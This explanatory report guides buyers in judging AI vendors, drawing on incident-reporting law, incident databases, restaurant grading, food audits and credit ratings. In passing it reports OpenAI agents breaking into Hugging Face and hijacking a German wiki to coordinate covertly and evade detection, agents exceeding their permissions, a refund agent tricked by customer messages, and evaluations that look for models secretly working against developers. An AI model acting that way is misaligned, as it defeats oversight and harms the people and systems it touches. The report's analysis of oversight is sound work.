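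The largest known AI break-in happened during a safety evaluation and did not physically hurt anyone. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The public would learn little about even a qualifying incident. Members of the public can submit reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, but they cannot read what companies submit. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the state can share them with lawmakers and the governor, possibly with redactions. Cal OES must also give lawmakers and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year (*What SB 53, California's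 new AI law, does*). Such a summary may reveal an industry-wide trend, but a retailer can't use it to compare two vendors.

The large developers must also send the emergency office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about dangers that have not yet caused an incident, but only if the company has recognised them.

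After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, likewise says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that deal with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation of the break-in, and the state sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit may bring out records that SB 53 did not.

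The EU's AI Act places a broader duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, its term for the most powerful ones. These providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. Companies that sign the code must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

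An outside judge would want these details, but the EU sends them to regulators. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. So outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline or filed only after Reuters began asking questions.

The EU rules also have gaps. The reporting duty begins once a provider places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the model that led the Hugging Face attack. The duty might still have applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also played a part, though a smaller one. The code's deadlines concern security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within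 weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly.

A separate article of the Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on that article, but the main duties for those systems, including logging, do not apply yet. For a product like the refund agent, the retailer will probably get its best incident reports through its own contract. The contract could require the vendor to report every wrongful payment and every attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, including those during internal testing, together with the number of sessions.

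### Public incident databases

Anyone can search the public databases of AI incidents, which rely heavily on press coverage. An event gets in only if someone notices it, someone makes it public and the database picks it up. More entries in a year may therefore mean more harm, more press interest or better search software.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such database and uses AI to write its summaries. Two of its entries give the wrong date for the German wiki incident, which happened in 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*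 (2026), combines the wiki incident with the Hugging Face break-in. Someone counting entries would find three for two incidents, and someone plotting them by year could place the wiki incident before OpenAI had built the agents responsible.

A retailer can still use these databases to look for incidents that a vendor has not mentioned. It should trace each entry to the original report and ask the vendor when it learned of the incident, who discovered it and whether there were others like it.

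## Reading scores, grades and certificates: evidence from food inspection

A retailer without time to trace an AI company's incidents can use a grade from a nonprofit, a score from university researchers or a certificate from an auditor. These ratings help the retailer only if companies with better ratings do less harm. That is hard to check for AI companies because outsiders learn of few serious incidents. It is easier to check for restaurants because health departments have scored them for decades and also record which ones made people ill.

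### Whether a score predicts an outbreak

Inspectors in Tennessee visited each restaurant about every six months and filled in a form with 44 items, worth up to 100 points. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) analysed 167,574 of these inspections, from January 1993 to April 2000, and found an average score of 82.2. The 49 restaurants that health departments had identified as the source of an outbreak between 1999 and 2002 averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection before the outbreak. A one-point gap could easily be chance, and a diner who checked the score would have had no useful warning.

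An earlier study in Seattle found that scores did predict outbreaks. *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 restaurants that had outbreaks in 1986 and early 1987 with 56 that had none. The outbreak restaurants had averaged 83.8 at their previous inspection, and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak, and those that broke food temperature rules were ten times as likely.

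*An assessment of the ability of routine restaurant inspections to predict food-borne outbreaks* (Cruz, Katz and Suarez, 2001) compared 51 Miami restaurants that had outbreaks with 76 others. It also found no difference in overall inspection result or in the average number of critical violations, the most serious kind. Only signs of vermin were associated with outbreaks. Restaurants with such signs had 3.3 times the odds of an outbreak, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 13.1.

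Later studies also had mixed results. In Finland, restaurants that had outbreaks had done no worse in inspections overall than other restaurants, and had received better marks for hand hygiene, according to Food Safety News' *Study assesses link between inspection results and outbreaks* (2022). Institutional kitchens that had outbreaks, however, had received worse marks for cleanliness. *Health department inspection criteria more likely to be associated with outbreak restaurants* reports that inspectors in Minnesota had recorded significantly more violations at restaurants that had outbreaks.

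These studies are weak tests because outbreaks are rare. Tennessee had about 13,000 restaurants, so 49 outbreaks in four years is roughly one a year for every 1,000 restaurants. An average based on only 49 restaurants is imprecise. If scores in Tennessee varied about as much as in Los Angeles, where the standard deviation was 11 points, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. Outbreak restaurants might then score, on average, anywhere from 4 points below the average to 2 points above it. The Tennessee data are therefore evidence against a gap as large as Seattle's 7 points, but not against a smaller one.

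The records are also incomplete because many people with food poisoning never report it, so researchers probably counted some restaurants as safe that had made customers ill. An inspection covers only one day, and in the Finnish study the typical outbreak came more than seven months later, by which time the restaurant might have fixed the faults or acquired new ones. The most common known cause was norovirus, which one sick cook can spread even in a clean kitchen.

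Even a score that predicts outbreaks may be little help in judging a single restaurant. Suppose a tenth of Tennessee's restaurants had poor scores and were five times as likely as the rest to have an outbreak. Only about 3 in 1,000 of the low-scoring restaurants would have one in a given year, so a diner would have little reason to avoid them. But they would account for 36% of all outbreaks, which would help a health department decide where to send its inspectors. Similarly, an insurer covering hundreds of AI vendors could use a score that would barely help a retailer choose between two.

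### What goes into the number

Part of the problem in Tennessee was that the total score counted many items that have little to do with illness. Only 13 of the 44 items were critical. Inspectors most often marked restaurants down for dirty or damaged floors, walls and surfaces that never touch food, and none of the 12 most common violations was critical. Yet 44% of the inspections that scored above 80 included at least one critical violation, as did 9,127 of those that scored above 90. Meanwhile, 1,698 inspections scored between 60 and 80 with no critical violations, so a diner who chose by total score could easily have picked the more dangerous kitchen.

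The total also depended on the inspector. Among the 190 inspectors who made at least 100 visits, average scores ranged from 69 to 92. Some inspectors may have had cleaner districts, but Jones and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the spread. All had received the same initial training, but the state had no formal system for restoring consistent standards afterwards. The 23-point range is more than three times the gap that Irwin and colleagues found in Seattle. Their study matched restaurants by health district and inspection date, which probably removed some of the differences between inspectors and may be one reason it found a pattern.

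One inspector's standards can also change during the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors recorded fewer violations at each successive visit of the day, and fewer when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time. Inspectors recorded more violations just after visiting a place with bad results. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would record 9.9% more violations if better scheduling removed the end-of-day effects and made the most of this extra vigilance. A restaurant at the end of the route may therefore score slightly better than it would have that morning.

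Past inspections are much better at predicting future inspections. Cai and Tsai (2026), in *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, trained a model on earlier inspections and tested it on later ones. An inspection counted as high-risk if the inspector recorded at least two critical violations, or one that the restaurant had not corrected. Given one inspection that turned out to be high-risk and one that did not, the model ranked the high-risk one higher about 85% of the time. The model predicted what inspectors would record, and nobody tested whether it could predict illness.

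The latest review of this research suggests that specific violations may be more informative than total scores. Across several studies, restaurants with outbreaks were more likely to have a history of violations involving sanitation, handwashing and cross-contamination, according to McDill (2026), in *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks*. Results varied with the studies' methods, according to Henderson (2026), in *Better Use of Restaurant Inspection Data Could Help Prevent Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*. Still, a buyer who can see the individual items behind a score should probably read those that concern the harm in question and ignore the total.

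### Whether publishing grades prevents illness

A grade that predicts badly could still help if restaurants clean up to earn a better one. Los Angeles County became the best-known test of this idea. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a window card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card.

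The early results looked excellent. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that compulsory grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more revenue than before, while those with a C took in about 1% less, so owners had a financial reason to earn a better grade. But scores might also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie therefore also checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that grading had reduced them by 20%.

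This became one of the most influential findings about public disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared in 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates over adopting grading and found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of them. Nobody had re-examined the result in nearly 15 years, and Ho and colleagues had themselves worked on food safety for three years on the assumption that it was right.

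They could reproduce the original figures but not the conclusion. Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California:

effect of grading = change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere in California

This comparison works only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without grading. It would not have, because the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California but not Northern California, peaking around 1994. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell in Los Angeles and also in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

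| Year | Los Angeles County (grading from January 1998) | Orange County (no grading) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of grading, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. The outbreak was hard to see in Jin and Leslie's hospital data because the data began in 1995, after the peak.

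Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They repeated the original calculation as if the other southern counties had introduced grading in 1998, although none of them had. The estimated reduction in hospital admissions from grading in those counties was 24% to 27%, the same range as for Los Angeles in the same data.

The original model also contained a statistical error. As a second comparison, Jin and Leslie had used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which grading should not affect. But their model applied a single trend, a fall of about 5%, to both foodborne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles. Between the years before grading and the years after it, foodborne admissions actually fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both. The model therefore estimated a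 24% benefit from grading, even though admissions had changed almost identically in the two areas.

With the error corrected and the southern counties as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grading was zero. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 18%, so the new study removes the evidence for a large benefit but doesn't prove that grading had no benefit.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their conclusion, noting that admissions in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California. They suggested that grading might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness…*, found this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square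 miles and the decline began years before grading. Inspectors also needed months to reach all of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed benefit appeared in full across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is stronger, because a contaminated egg supply explains both where and when admissions fell. Both sides agree that the original model needed correcting.

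The evidence from New York City, which introduced letter grades in 2010, is more favourable. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) reports that salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state over the next five years. Infections are far more numerous than hospital admissions, so counts of them are less subject to chance. But this study also compares one city with the rest of its state, so anything else that changed only in the city could distort the result.

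Using a survey of 70 local health agencies, Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent…*, found that 1,000 more routine inspections a year were associated with about 5% fewer reported outbreaks. Their results for grading are hard to believe. Agencies that used letter grades reported 93% fewer outbreaks, while agencies that used numerical scores reported nearly three times as many. If both estimates were right, an agency using only letters would have about a fortieth of the outbreaks of a similar agency using only numbers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the public finds letters easier to understand, but they acknowledge that their sample was too small. The confidence interval they print for letter grades doesn't contain their own estimate, probably because of a misprint.

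The survey's most believable result is that agencies with a central database of customers' complaints reported twice as many outbreaks as those without one. Their restaurants were probably no dirtier, so the difference probably reflects better detection. A low count of outbreaks, or of AI incidents, can mean that nobody was putting the reports together.

### Top marks before deadly outbreaks

Food companies also rely on private audits of their suppliers. In 2008 an auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Salmonella from the company's products then made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. The company had paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. It had also shipped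 some products with false laboratory certificates.

Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to two of the company's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and had declined to buy from either. The inspectors were looking for hazards that could end up in Nestlé's products, and they could reject the supplier.

Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, received a score of 96% and another "superior" rating from an auditor in July 2011. People began falling ill within about a week. Listeria on the farm's melons killed 33 people and sickened well over 100 others. The farm had recently replaced its washing equipment and was no longer adding disinfectant to the water. Investigators for a US House committee found that the auditor had noted the missing disinfectant on the first page of the report, so a buyer who read that page would have learned more than one who saw only the score.

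These two disasters show how a plant can earn a high mark while a lethal hazard is present. The peanut auditor did not know which hazard mattered most, and the melon auditor used a scoring system that gave almost no weight to the most important hazard at that plant. An expert in office software who audits a refund agent could make the peanut auditor's mistake by checking password rules thoroughly but not checking whether a customer's message can trick the agent into paying. The two cases can't show how often high marks mislead buyers, because newspapers don't write about "superior" plants that never make anyone ill.

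### What the AI indexes score

The three marks that AI buyers are most likely to see are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

| Mark | What the assessors judge | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (2026) | Companies' safety practices, in six areas | Three of nine companies got a C or better overall; xAI got an F |
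| Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025) | How much companies disclose, on 100 indicators | The average for 13 companies was 41; IBM led with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has and follows procedures for managing AI | Certified or not; failed applicants have no reason to announce it |

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these marks predicts harm, and such a test would be even weaker than the restaurant studies. Suppose three of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have a serious incident next year, and all three are among the six that scored below C. Chance alone would produce this apparently perfect prediction about 24% of the time (20 of the 84 possible sets of three companies).

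Single cases don't settle the question either. In the December 2025 edition of the index, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the highest overall grade, a C+. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This looks a little like the peanut plant's rating, but a C+ is a much weaker endorsement than "superior", and an index can be right about which companies are more careful even if one of them has an accident. OpenAI's models were also among the most capable, so the company had more opportunity to cause this kind of harm than a competitor with weaker models and worse practices. Some lower-graded companies may also have had incidents they never noticed or disclosed.

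The restaurant evidence suggests looking at more than the overall grade. The index covers subjects from present-day harms to plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. A retailer worried about refunds might reasonably ignore those plans, while a government might care about them most. It would also help to know how much the seven graders disagreed. If some are much stricter than others, as in Tennessee, replacing panel members could change the average even if the companies stayed the same. The grade also applies to the company that developed the underlying model, and the vendor that built the retailer's product on that model may have been less careful.

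*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores only whether companies disclose information on topics such as their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models. A company can earn a point for disclosing an alarming fact as well as a reassuring one. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that outsiders can find out a lot about its models, which makes them easier to judge, but it is not evidence that they are safer than a model from a company that scored 40.

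The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the researchers had also revised the indicators and assessed a different set of companies. A change in criteria can shift scores considerably on its own. When Los Angeles County changed its restaurant inspection criteria in July 1997, before it introduced grade cards, scores rose by about 8 points, and Jin and Leslie presumed that no restaurant had become cleaner. That rise was nearly twice the improvement they attributed to the cards. A journalist comparing two editions of an AI index should therefore first check which indicators stayed the same.

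Publishing the scores might still push companies to disclose more, just as Los Angeles restaurants raised their inspection scores. But more disclosure might not reduce harm, and in Los Angeles the evidence that higher scores reduced harm did not hold up.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, which includes its policies, division of responsibilities and procedures for assessing and reviewing risk. The international bodies ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. Separate certification bodies audit applicants, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI and decide how to treat them. It does not set a maximum rate of wrongful refunds, and the auditor does not have to try to fool the product.

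A company can therefore hold the certificate while an important control is missing. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but the bioweapon filters it introduced that May did not run on its contractors' traffic until April 2026. A buyer could not have learned of this gap from the certificate. The contractors' platforms may have been outside the scope of the audit. Good management procedures may also have helped Anthropic find and report the gap, which is the kind of benefit the standard is meant to bring.

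A certificate should reassure a buyer less if many careless companies could get one. Nobody publishes the share of applicants that fail, and some companies never apply because they expect to fail. Staufer and colleagues found that certificates of some kind are common among widely used agents. The retailer should probably treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as modest evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for AI risk, and as very weak evidence about how often the agent pays the wrong person.

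The papers behind the certificate are more informative. The certificate states its scope, so the retailer can check that it covers the refund agent and not just, say, the vendor's research department. The standard also requires a company to draw up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left others out. The retailer can ask for this statement, any faults the auditor recorded, and the dates the vendor corrected them. At Jensen Farms, the auditor had noted the missing disinfectant in this kind of record.

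## When the company chooses and pays its assessor: evidence from credit ratings

A company that wants a certificate normally chooses and pays its own auditor, as the Peanut Corporation of America did before it received its "superior" rating. An auditor who hopes for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Credit ratings offer some of the best measurements of how much this incentive matters, because agencies have worked for both investors and borrowers, and anyone can later check which borrowers failed to repay.

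A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but those investors could share them with others who hadn't paid. Since the 1970s, the largest agencies have charged the issuer, the company selling the bond, and let everyone else read the rating for free. The issuer also gives the agency confidential financial information and sees the proposed rating before the public does.

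### How honest agencies produce flattering ratings

Issuer payment can bias the ratings investors see even if every agency gives its honest opinion. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire only the one whose view is most favorable, a practice known as rating shopping.

Suppose a bond deserves a BBB. Each agency gives it a BBB half the time, an A a quarter of the time and a BB a quarter of the time, so its errors cancel out on average. If the issuer asks three agencies whose errors are independent, at least one of them will offer an A with probability

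1 − 0.75³ = 0.58

Investors will see a BB only if all three agencies say BB, which happens less than 2% of the time (0.25³ ≈ 0.016).

| Agencies asked | Published rating too high | Correct | Too low | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 50% | 6% | +0.38 |
| 3 | 58% | 41% | 2% | +0.56 |
| 5 | 76% | 24% | 0.1% | +0.76 |

If investors knew that the issuer had asked three agencies, they could mark the bond down by about half a grade. If they don't know, they will trust some ratings too much and unfairly discount issuers that asked only one. Publishing all three opinions would remove the bias, and their average would be more accurate than any one of them.

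The bias also depends on how much the agencies disagree. If each were right 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a grade too high or too low, an issuer that asked three and published the highest rating would get an inflated one only 14% of the time. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) develop this point in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. When a security is simple, honest agencies give similar ratings and the issuer gains little by shopping. As securities become more complex, their ratings differ more and the published ones rise.

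Strict agencies also lose business when issuers shop for ratings, which gives them a reason to become less strict. In 2008, the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their initial reviews of mortgage securities whether or not the issuer hired them. They also agreed to disclose which securities they had reviewed, so investors could see when an agency had reviewed a security but not rated it.

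### When S&P began charging issuers

S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1974, four years after Moody's did. Because Moody's did not change who paid in 1974, its ratings provide a comparison for measuring the effect of payment itself. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

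*The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* studies the same changes and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It points out that a company with a contract has more reason to share private information with its agency. After an agency began charging the companies it rated, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of an agency that still charged investors. Its more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. On this view, S&P had been rating some companies too low because it knew too little about them.

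Both explanations may be partly right. Better information doesn't easily explain why only some bonds gained, although the companies paying the highest fees may also have had the most to reveal. Leniency alone doesn't explain why ratings would become better at predicting default. Either way, an investor comparing S&P ratings from 1973 and 1975 would have needed to know that the payer had changed.

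A rating agency's owners, like its customers, can influence its ratings. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two firms held important stakes more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size of the stake and how long they had held it, and Moody's ratings were not more informative in a way that would explain the difference.

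### Competition and the mortgage securities

The effect of competition from a third issuer-paid agency is uncertain. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third such agency, which gained market share faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share of an industry grew, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) argued that the industries where Fitch grew differed in other ways, and found no ratings inflation after accounting for those differences.

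The result was better when investors paid the new agency. Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones, one such agency, began covering them, and found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk. An issuer can avoid hiring a strict agency, but it can't stop one that investors pay from publishing a harsher rating that people can compare with S&P's.

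The worst failures involved mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, with the bottom layer absorbing losses first and the top layer last. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) did the same with pools of other debt, often including layers of mortgage securities. A bank could sell a CDO for more if an agency rated a larger share of it AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA share that a leading agency's own model supported with the share the agency approved for 916 CDOs. The agency frequently approved more than its model supported, and it made the largest upward adjustments where the model supported the least. The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This suggests that the adjustments were not mainly good judgement, although analysts know things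 the model leaves out and may have good reasons to depart from it.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated about 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year. Former employees testified that managers had wanted them to focus on revenue and market share. The downgrades show how badly the ratings failed, but not how much of the failure was due to issuers paying for their ratings, since a nationwide fall in house prices would have hurt many honest ratings too. Griffin and Tang's comparison is better evidence of bias because it measures the agency's ratings against its own model.

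### Why ordinary corporate ratings still work

Issuers also pay for ordinary corporate ratings, which have done much better. In S&P's records since 1981, an average of roughly a quarter of companies rated CCC or below have defaulted within a year, compared with about 3% of those rated B and well under 1% of those rated BBB. Ratings can be slightly generous and still rank borrowers correctly. The Washington think tank PPI credits the issuer-pays market with consistently producing high-quality ratings, and asks whether it offers lessons for certifying the safety of new products.

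The usual explanation for why an agency would rate its paying clients honestly is that investors would stop relying on an agency that sold its opinions, and no single fee would be worth the damage to its reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument but notes several studies finding that who pays affects the average level of ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a concern that neither reputation nor the threat of penalties is enough to deter agencies from inflating ratings.

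Reputation can restrain a rating agency only if people find out when its ratings are wrong. With corporate bonds they do, because agencies rate thousands of companies, some default every year, and bond prices provide a daily check on the ratings. No single company supplies much of an agency's income. Mortgage securities, by contrast, had a short record, mostly from years when house prices were rising, and a small number of banks brought the agencies a great deal of business.

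AI evaluation is closer to the mortgage case. The methods are new, serious failures are rare or hidden, and a few companies control access to the most capable models. But AI evaluators usually publish their reasoning at length, while a rating agency's customers may look only at the letter grades. Some evaluators also refuse payment.

### Who chose the evaluator and who pays

An AI company can shop for an evaluator without commissioning several opinions, because it can read each candidate's past reports. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute while offering access to another evaluator. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new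 models from either company. The institute broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but the companies may have had other reasons for turning it down, such as security or timing, so the refusals are at most weak evidence that they wanted to avoid a strict tester. Anyone judging a system's safety should still ask why the company chose its evaluator and which others had asked to do the work.

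OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. Anthropic is paying Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, to supply evaluators who will work inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so an outsider would want to know how much of that business depends on Anthropic's models.

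METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but takes credits for using their models. Free use of a model is worth much less to an evaluator than a fee it could spend on salaries. But an evaluator that refuses the fee still depends on the company, which can deny it access next time.

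METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a buyer would most like to see.

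An evaluator can study an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without asking the developer. METR lists its evaluations of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. As with Egan-Jones, the company being judged cannot dismiss the evaluator. But the evaluator receives no confidential records, so an outsider may have to choose between an evaluator who knows more and one who depends less on the company.

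Evaluators can also have indirect ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, their investors, charities those investors fund, and evaluators the charities support. Staff also move among these organisations. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors had funded the groups that inspect oil companies, and applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less.

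These ties give outsiders a reason to check the evaluators' work, but Bak-Coleman does not measure whether any of them changed a finding. Kedia and colleagues could look for bias at Moody's because S&P had rated the same bonds. A similar test for AI would compare reports on the same model by evaluators with and without such ties, but nobody appears to have done this. Cutting every tie would be difficult because many of the people who know how to test these models learned to do so at AI companies.

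A common fund would remove some of the pressure. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), and Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry money. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately when they were paid centrally, assigned at random, and had their work checked. Pooled money would probably help less if the company could still choose who got it.

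### What the evaluator could examine

An evaluator's scope and access determine which faults it could have found. Readers can easily mistake a favourable report on one part of a system for a favourable report on the whole. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review how it had estimated the worst that criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release with open weights. OpenAI adopted five of METR's most urgent recommendations in full and one in part. But METR's *gpt oss methodology review* (2025) explains that OpenAI did not share the thresholds it used to decide whether the risk was high. METR could therefore judge how OpenAI had measured the risk, but could not fully check OpenAI's conclusion that the measured risk was low enough.

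After the Hugging Face break-in, several companies promised much deeper access. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internals during training.

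These agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and with selected internal tests, transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which will help readers tell whether it found no problem or could not look.

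Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

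EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer. An inconclusive result would be honest, but a company could still advertise that Apollo had assessed it. The retailer should therefore check what the evaluator concluded as well as who it was.

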